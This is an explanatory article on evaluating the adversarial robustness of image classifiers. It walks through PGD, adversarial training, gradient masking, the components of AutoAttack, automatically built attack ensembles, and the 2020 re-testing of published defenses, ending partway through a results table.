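# AutoAttack and the re-evaluation of adversarially trained models

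## Robust accuracy, projected-gradient attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the best-known case, a network that labels a photograph correctly will often give it another label, with high confidence, after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but others quickly broke most of them. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones, has lasted. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than fifty defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that are not tuned to each defense. Classifiers trained against a strong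 multi-step attack mostly lost a few points of accuracy, while some other defenses fell to almost zero. These results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

### The threat model and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little until it states which attacker the classifier is supposed to withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the results that matter here the goal is any wrong label at all, and the attacker knows everything about the network, its weights included (a "white-box" attack). What remains is the capability, and a single number fixes it. Let $x$ be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, let $y$ be its correct label, and let $f(x)$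 be the label the classifier gives. The attacker may use any image in the threat set

$$S(x) = \{\, z \in [0,1]^d : \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\|z - x\|_\infty$, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any one of them. The attacker can therefore change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. An image $z$ in $S(x)$ with $f(z) \neq y$ is an adversarial example for $x$.

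The usual radius depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale computers use to store brightness. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it is 4/255. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits stay legible under much larger changes, it is 0.3. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real attackers poorly. They defend using them because the definition is exact and, they argue, a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

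Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker picks from the threat set. For $n$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(z) = y_i \ \text{for every}\ z \in S(x_i) \,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure. All the difficulty sits in the word "every". A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at radius 8/255 each of them can take up to 17 stored levels, so the number of images in one threat set runs to almost 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all.

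### Projected gradient descent

Attackers instead use the network's gradients to search for a misclassified input. Whether the predicted label is wrong is a yes-or-no outcome, which gives the search no direction to follow. An attack therefore maximizes a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. This is usually cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's probability for the correct class. One backward pass computes how $L$ would change with each pixel.

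Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats a small step of this kind. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big( x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)) \big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ then pulls the result back into the threat set, which for the maximum norm just means clipping. Take a pixel with brightness 100 and a radius of 8: it may range from 92 to 108, and a step of 2 that would carry it from 107 to 109 leaves it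 at 108. (The procedure climbs, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.)

The attack usually starts at a random point in the threat set instead of at the original image. Since the end point can depend on the starting point, a thorough attacker repeats the attack from several starting points, and each run is called a restart.

### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put a second optimization inside the first:

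$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{z \in S(x)} L(\theta, z, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst image the attacker could present, given the current weights. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make that loss as low as possible on average over the data (the $\mathbb{E}$). If the resulting value were close to zero, no attack within the threat set could fool the network, including attacks not yet invented.

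In practice, PGD is used to approximate the inner maximum and is called the inner attack. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the gradient at the true inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. Those conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

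For MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, their inner attack took 40 steps of size 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 8$, it took 7 steps of size 2, where $\epsilon$ and the step size are on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack started from a random point each time and used no restarts within a batch, because each image would get a new starting point on the next pass through the data. From here on, "standard adversarial training" means this recipe. It needs large networks. Very small ones trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image.

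Adversarial training also lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate. The MNIST network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack the team tried.

Mądry and colleagues argued from experiment that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist other attacks. For a handful of test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the runs ended at many different places but at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does, so robustness to PGD would extend to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods seldom land. The experiment also measured only one loss, cross-entropy, which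 can rise without making the network's prediction wrong.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled, because it produces an image inside the threat set that the classifier gets wrong and that anyone can check. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist where the search did not look. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. For example, the MNIST network's accuracy was 95.6% under a single gradient step, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts, with no change to the network.

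*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which PGD can miss an adversarial input that exists. The input is a single number, the classifier is linear, and there are three classes. Moving the input left eventually raises one wrong class's score above the correct class's. Moving it right raises the other wrong class's score, but not enough to overtake the correct class within the threat set. If an attack starts in the right half and raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, it moves to the right-hand edge and stops there with the label still correct. The attack therefore fails from half of all random starts, and with two starts it still fails a quarter of the time.

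Different attacks can succeed on different images, so evaluators should count an image as robustly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose that a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on 40 of these and attack B on 38, so its accuracy is 50% under A and 52% under B. If both attacks succeed on 30 images, A alone on another 10 and B alone on another 8, then at least one attack succeeds on 48 images, and evaluators should report a robust accuracy of 42%. The true robust accuracy may be lower still. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting, though they note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. AutoAttack counts the same way, and Croce and Hein point out that attacks with similar totals may succeed on different images.

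Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST classifier in the 2020 survey, the developers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were safe. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which is an upper bound, so the true figure lies within that 0.64-point range. Such cases were rare because the proof methods of the time mostly required a network designed for them, and the computation was often infeasible for ordinary networks of even modest size.

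### Gradient masking

A gradient search can fail either because the threat set contains no adversarial example or because the gradients don't lead to the ones that exist. The second case is called gradient masking, and it is easy to cause. For example, replacing a network's output probabilities with 1 for the winning class and 0 for the rest changes none of its decisions, so every adversarial example remains, but the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

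Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some put a non-differentiable operation in front of the network, some added randomness that made any single gradient misleading, and some ran the input through a computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation. The team built attacks to get around each obstacle and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, independently reached the same conclusion that year, partly with attacks that use no gradients.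 Their attacks cut the accuracy of one defense, which had won a public competition, from 75% to 0% on ImageNet.

The two defenses of the nine that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training. Standard adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). The other, a variant that needs less compute, kept 15% at about half that radius, where the standard version keeps over 70%.

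Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses, also included adversarial training. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds; with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradients do not pass through this encoding, so its developers designed a substitute attack, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy under the same attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result, then attacked the network using the exact encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. The training had made the network robust to the developers' weak attack, but this stronger one reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

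### Robust, or only robust to PGD?

The same suspicion applies to standard adversarial training, which trains a network to make PGD fail. The network can do this by moving its decision boundaries away from the data, or by changing its loss surface so that PGD misses adversarial examples that still exist. Testing the network with PGD afterwards cannot show which of these happened. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense only with the attack it was trained on, however strong that attack seems. Uesato and colleagues use a model's "obscurity" to an attack to mean the gap between the model's true adversarial risk and the risk that the attack reveals.

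They also made an early attempt to measure it by running SPSA against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at pairs of points a small but finite distance apart, without computing the gradient. If PGD training had merely roughened the loss surface at fine scale, SPSA might have done better than PGD. It did worse, leaving 51% accuracy against PGD's 47%, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. Uesato and colleagues rightly called this "far from conclusive", since gradient-free search is inefficient and may have been too weak to expose anything.

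The suspicion that a network masks its gradients would be confirmed if another attack, within the same threat set, fooled it on a large share of the images that survive PGD. The evidence would be especially strong if that attack used no gradients or took its adversarial images from a different network, because an attacker with full access should do better than one without. Success at a larger radius or in another norm would not count, because it falls outside the threat set. No single result can rule out masking, but the case against it grows stronger if attacks with different losses, starting points and uses of gradients all give robust accuracy close to PGD's and fool the network on few additional images. A drop of two or three points is harder to interpret, because its size alone does not show whether PGD stopped too early or maximized the wrong loss, or whether the network masks its gradients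 around a small number of images.

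## How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack consists of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that Croce and Hein modified to choose the step size automatically. The other two, FAB and the Square Attack, already existed and search for adversarial examples quite differently.

### Where ordinary PGD falls short

PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on the size chosen. If the steps are too large, the image repeatedly overshoots the best point, and if they are too small, the attack may run out of iterations before reaching it. A fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, which are far easier than attacking a network.

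PGD also doesn't adapt to its iteration budget, so its first 20 steps are the same whether the evaluator allows 20 or 1,000. It keeps the same step size whether or not the loss is rising. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at seven step sizes from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at the very small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. A large number of iterations is therefore weak evidence that an evaluation was thorough.

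### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD begins with large steps that can cross the whole set of allowed perturbations and shortens them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations.

The first step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of the range open to each pixel. At a radius of 8 brightness levels that is a step of 16, which takes a pixel from anywhere in its range to one of the ends. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the previous move:

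$$u^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big( x^t + \alpha_t\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t)) \big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big( x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1}) \big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the current step size and $u^{t+1}$ is the point that a plain PGD step would reach. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 and the first step takes it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, a plain step would take the pixel to 92. Auto-PGD moves it three quarters of that distance, 12 levels down, and adds a quarter of the previous move, 2 levels up, so the pixel lands on 98. This momentum term reduces the swings that such large steps would cause.

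At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iteration budget. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6% of the budget. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

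The algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first interval, that means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. An attack can raise the loss on three steps, lose all of the gain on the fourth, and repeat this indefinitely. Three quarters of its steps are then successful, but the loss does not increase overall.

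After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it should take place around the best candidate. If the algorithm halves the step at all eight checkpoints, a first step of 16 brightness levels shrinks to a sixteenth of a level.

Because the checkpoints are fractions of the iteration budget, a longer run explores for longer. With 1,000 iterations, Auto-PGD keeps its first step size until iteration 220. Croce and Hein found that the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher than in short ones.

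### A loss that does not depend on scale

A better step rule does not help if the loss gives no direction. Let $s_i$ be the logit, or raw score, of class $i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the network computes from the logits. Cross-entropy and its gradient are

$$L = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}, \qquad \nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x s_i$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' own gradients, and the weights depend on the probabilities. For example, if four classes have logits (5, 4, 1, 0), with the true class first, their probabilities are about 0.72, 0.26, 0.013 and 0.005, and the weights are about −0.28, 0.26, 0.013 and 0.005. These weights give an attack a clear direction to follow.

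Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change their ranking for any image, so the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the true class's probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and its weight becomes zero. The runner-up's probability is about $e^{-100}$, or $2^{-144}$. Its weight also becomes zero, because single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, ordinarily goes down only to about $2^{-126}$. (Some processors keep numbers as small as $2^{-149}$ at reduced accuracy, but multiplying by 110 would make the weight zero there too.) PGD under the maximum norm uses only the gradient's sign, so it could work with a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient has no sign and the image doesn't change. Some published networks had logits large enough to cause this without deliberate rescaling.

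The margin loss, which subtracts the true class's logit from the highest wrong-class logit, avoids the exponentials. It also relates directly to the decision, since it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. But its value still grows with the logits, from −1 to −100 in the example, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein removed the dependence by dividing the margin by another difference of logits. Writing $s_{(1)} \geq s_{(2)} \geq s_{(3)} \geq \dots$ for the logits in descending order, their difference of logits ratio is

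$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

For the logits (5, 4, 1, 0), where the first class is correct, the DLR loss equals $-(5-4)/(5-1) = -0.25$. For (500, 400, 100, 0) it equals $-100/400$, which is also −0.25. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and is positive when it misclassifies it. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

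A targeted attack, which pushes the image towards one chosen class $t$, runs into the same difficulty if $t$ ranks third. Croce and Hein therefore changed the denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{s_y - s_t}{s_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{(3)} + s_{(4)}\big)}$$

If the target in the example is the class with logit 1, the loss is $-4/4.5$, or about −0.89. With the original denominator, the loss would be $-4/4 = -1$ and would stay at −1 as long as the true class ranked first and the target third.

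### Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD

To separate the effect of the step rule from that of the loss, Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks from published defenses, all trained for robustness in the maximum norm. They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts, and they repeated the comparison with each of the three losses. They counted Auto-PGD as better on a network only if it beat the best of the six versions on that network. The averages below compare it with the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$.

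| Loss | Networks (of 43) on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step $\epsilon/4$ | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The step rule lowers accuracy under attack by one or two points on average. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers it by more than four, but about three quarters of that difference comes from three networks on which cross-entropy fails badly, so the average is misleading. The margin and DLR losses perform about equally on average, but the margin loss has worse failures. On individual networks, it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

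Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on networks where the extreme step of $2\epsilon$ worked best. On one of these networks, using cross-entropy, PGD with that step reduced accuracy to 57.3%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 62.0%. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses distort the loss surface so much that jumping across the threat set, a kind of informed random search, works better than climbing the surface gradually. Auto-PGD reduces its step size when large steps stop raising the loss, which is the wrong response on such a surface.

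### FAB

Auto-PGD searches for a high loss inside a threat set of fixed radius. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the evaluator then checks whether that change is within $\epsilon$. One FAB run therefore gives a result for every radius. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) built the attack around the decision boundary, the surface where the true class and a wrong class tie for the highest logit.

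If the network were linear, each boundary between two classes would be flat, and a formula would give the nearest point on it. FAB treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the current image. For each wrong class $l$, it estimates the distance to the boundary in the maximum norm as

$$d_l = \frac{|s_l - s_y|}{\|\nabla_x s_l - \nabla_x s_y\|_1}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, which is the fastest rate at which the gap can close when all pixels change at once. With a gap of 1 and a rate of 50, the estimated distance is 0.02, or about five brightness levels.

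FAB picks the class whose boundary seems nearest and approximates that boundary as flat. It then finds the points on this flat approximation closest to the current image and to the original image. The next image is a weighted average of these two points, pushed slightly further to help it cross the real boundary. The point closest to the original keeps the search from drifting away from the original image. This point gets less weight when the current image is close to the boundary, because the flat approximation is reliable only near the current image.

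Once the network mislabels the image, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. Repeating this moves the image along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original. Finally, FAB interpolates three times between the best adversarial image and the original to remove some of the remaining overshoot.

FAB has no step size, because its estimate of the distance to the decision boundary determines how far each move goes. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the gap between them and the rate at which that gap changes by 100, so the estimated distance stays the same. Croce and Hein prove that neither rescaling the logits nor adding a constant to them changes FAB's output. The saturation that stops attacks using cross-entropy therefore does not stop FAB. But FAB still needs the logits' gradients, and if the logits change in jumps,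 a linear estimate of the boundary's location can be worthless.

### The Square Attack

The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients and needs only the scores that a network returns. It tries a random change to the input, queries the network, and keeps the change if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class has shrunk.

The version for the maximum norm starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe shifts every colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to this pattern. Each later proposal adds either $2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to each colour channel across a randomly placed square. After clipping, each pixel value in the square is exactly $\epsilon$ above or below the original, unless that would take it past black or full brightness. Successful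 attacks in this norm usually end with changes of $\pm\epsilon$, so skipping smaller changes loses little.

The squares shrink over time, as the step size does in Auto-PGD, but on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, the side of the square falls from 29 pixels to 4. The schedule was meant for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000, before the last two halvings.

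Each proposal changes the image by a finite amount, and the attack compares only the scores before and after the change, so it still works when the gradient at the image is zero, noisy or undefined. Rescaling the logits has no effect either, since a change that shrinks the correct class's lead still shrinks it after multiplication by 100. The method's weakness is that each query provides very little information. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, it found fewer adversarial examples than the gradient attacks, but on the MNIST networks it was usually the strongest of the four attacks.

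### The standard version

AutoAttack runs the four attacks with these settings:

| Component | What it tries to do | Runs per image | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Raise the loss, towards any wrong class | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | Reach one chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | Find the smallest change that reaches one chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 iterations |
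| Square Attack | Shrink the true class's lead | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting helps Auto-PGD because it keeps the search from getting stuck on a wrong class that will never overtake the true one, an idea Gowal and colleagues had already used in their MultiTargeted attack. Targeting helps FAB by saving time and memory. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each iteration, which takes too much of both with a hundred or a thousand classes, while the targeted version considers only one boundary at a time.

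AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the 20 runs succeeds. On one network in the survey, FAB alone reduced accuracy to 31.19% and targeted Auto-PGD alone reduced it to 33.61%, but all four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%.

Pooling matters more as a safeguard against any one attack failing badly. Croce and Hein looked for the network on which each attack fell furthest behind the best of the four. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 70 for the Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and just under 12 for Auto-PGD on targeted DLR. FAB's largest gap was on a network with discontinuous outputs, where it found no adversarial examples while the Square Attack cut accuracy from 79% to 20%. These gaps only compare the attacks with one another, so a network on which all four fail would not show up in them.

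### What "parameter-free" means

AutoAttack is "parameter-free" in the sense that the user does not set its parameters, which include the first step of $2\epsilon$, the momentum of 0.75, the success threshold of 75%, the 100 iterations, the nine targets and the 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein kept the same values for every dataset, network and norm in their survey. The radius and norm come from the robustness claim being tested. Fixing the settings this way prevents an evaluator from weakening the test by choosing them poorly, and it makes results from different papers comparable.

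AutoAttack's fixed settings are not enough for every network. With the standard settings, accuracy on a network with discontinuous outputs was 20.4% on the full test set. When Croce and Hein gave the Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

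### Defenses that use randomness

Some defenses add a random element to the network, which can make any single gradient misleading. AutoAttack's version for these defenses computes the gradient 20 times at each Auto-PGD step and follows the average. Athalye and colleagues had used this technique to break randomized defenses. Auto-PGD runs once on cross-entropy and once on DLR, both without targets. The Square Attack accepts a proposal only if it shrinks the true class's lead on average over 20 queries. Because this takes many queries, the attack stops after 1,000 iterations.

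This version leaves out FAB, which places its images as close to the boundary as it can. An image that has only just crossed the boundary will often cross back when the network's random element changes. Maximizing cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class even after the label has changed, so the image moves further into the wrong region. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was the strongest component against the randomized defenses in the survey, which is one reason Croce and Hein kept it in the standard version.

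The scoring also changes. For each test image, the evaluator classifies every adversarial version five times and keeps the attack that fooled the network most often. It then reports the average accuracy over the five runs.

### Ensembles built by search

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's components by hand. Two later projects used a search algorithm to choose the components, and they differ in how they combine the attacks.

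*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) links attacks in a chain, so that each one starts from the image the previous one produced. An early attack can move the image near the decision boundary, which makes a later attack's task easier. In one example with no norm limit on the attacker, a geometric distortion followed by a single gradient step produced a 26% higher error rate than running the two separately and pooling the results. Under a norm limit, the combined changes could take the image outside the threat set, so the method clips or rescales the total change between attacks.

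Their pool has 32 operations: six attacks for the maximum norm, six for the Euclidean norm, 19 without a norm limit, and one that does nothing, which allows shorter chains. The search also chooses each attack's maximum size of change and number of steps, with eight possible values for each setting. Seven operations are available for the maximum norm, so a chain of three has $(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3$ possible forms, or about 90 million.

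Mao and colleagues search among these with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It starts from random chains, recombines and mutates them, and favours those that fool the network on many images with few gradient computations. For CIFAR-10, the search uses 4,000 training images. It can run separately on each defense, or once on an adversarially trained network, with the best chain then reused on other networks. The final evaluation pools the images from every stage of the chain, much as AutoAttack pools the results of its component attacks.

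Fitting an attack to a particular defense is fair when the network has no randomness, because a better-fitted attack can only bring the upper bound closer to the true robust accuracy. However, it makes defenses harder to compare, because they are no longer tested with the same attack.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, object that the composite method still leaves people to choose the length of the chain and the trade-off between strength and cost. Their own method, AutoAE, runs the attacks separately, as AutoAttack does, and builds the ensemble greedily. Let $Q(A)$ be the share of images that ensemble $A$ breaks. At each round, AutoAE adds the attack $a$ and the number of steps $t$ that maximize

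$$\frac{Q(A + \langle a, t \rangle) - Q(A)}{t}$$

which is the gain in broken images per step spent. Suppose that on 100 images one attack breaks 40 in 32 steps and another breaks 45 in 63 steps. The first round picks the cheaper attack, at 1.25 images per step against 0.71. In the next round, only images that have survived so far count, so an attack that duplicates the one already chosen gains almost nothing. The process ends when no addition breaks another image or when the best addition would take the total past 1,000 steps. If the same attack appears more than once, AutoAE keeps only its longest run.

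An ensemble can break each image only once, so the benefit of adding a given attack never increases as the ensemble grows. From this, Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy choice reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same total number of steps. They also prove that, with no cap on steps, the expected number needed to break every image is at most four times the minimum. These guarantees hold for the network and images used in the construction and for the attacks in the pool. They are also loose. If the best possible ensemble broke half the images, the guaranteed success rate would be only 32%, whereas the disputes over adversarially trained networks concern a few percentage points.

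For the maximum norm, the pool held five attacks: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on DLR, FAB, the MultiTargeted attack, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses the margin loss. Liu and colleagues ran these in advance on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images against an adversarially trained network ranked 49th on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses. The search then only had to look up which images each attack had succeeded on. After seven rounds and the removal of duplicates, four attacks remained. The same procedure for the Euclidean norm left three. Both ensembles included the two Auto-PGD attacks and the MultiTargeted attack, which maximize three different losses.

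Every attack in AutoAE's pool uses gradients, which excludes the Square Attack. The composite method's pool for the maximum norm also omits it. Even if the Square Attack had been in AutoAE's pool, the search would probably not have selected it, because the ensemble was optimized on a network that gradient attacks handle well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAE may do poorly if the candidate attacks are too similar or if the network is too weak to separate good ensembles from bad ones.

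## The 2020 re-evaluation of published defenses

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2018 and 2020. Each paper had proposed a way to make image classifiers robust and reported the robust accuracy it achieved. The drop for each classifier is the difference between its reported robust accuracy and the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

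### The sample

Of these classifiers, 49 are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. Their developers trained 43 of them to resist changes limited in the maximum norm, which measures the largest single entry of a change. The other six are meant to resist changes limited in the Euclidean norm, which measures the overall size of a change. The remaining classifiers are randomized, and Croce and Hein tested them separately.

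Two training runs of the same recipe give somewhat different networks, so a robust accuracy applies to only one set of weights. The original weights were public for 42 of the deterministic networks, and developers privately sent the weights for another four. Croce and Hein retrained the last three with the developers' code. They attacked each network on the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 validation images.

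Several teams did not reply to requests for models or code, or could supply neither. If teams with fragile defenses were the least likely to respond, the survey makes the field look better than it was, but lost files are an equally plausible explanation. Some papers also contributed more than one network. The proportions below therefore describe this collection and are not a failure rate for published defenses in general.

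### The drops

Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks. The drop was larger than 10 points for 13 networks and larger than 30 points for eight of those. Among the other 36, the median drop was 2.9 points and the largest was 9.15. Only two networks had drops between 10 and 23 points.

The exception is a network whose developers had reported 52.81% robust accuracy, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had left little for AutoAttack to find because they had already attacked the network with a variant of PGD that ran 200 iterations from each of 180 starting points, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient iterations per image, plus 5,000 queries.

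The table shows eleven of the networks. Engstrom and colleagues released their network with a software library for adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained the early-stopped network in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* with the standard recipe, but kept the weights from the best point of training instead of the last. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness. Carmon and colleagues added unlabeled images to the training data. The last group contains networks trained with three other ways of producing altered images, and a network from Taghanaki and colleagues with a kernel-based mapping meant to weaken the attacker's changes.

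| Group | Network | Dataset and radius | Reported (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| Standard adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 89.62 | 88.50 | 1.12 |
| Standard adversarial training | Engstrom and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.29 | 49.25 | 4.04 |
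| Standard adversarial training | Engstrom and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.38 | 27.6 | 5.78 |
| Standard adversarial training | Early-stopped network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58 | 53.42 | 4.58 |
| Close relatives | TRADES | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| Close relatives | Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |
| Collapsed | Feature scattering | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
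| Collapsed | Adversarial interpolation | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
| Collapsed | Bilateral training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 39.97 |
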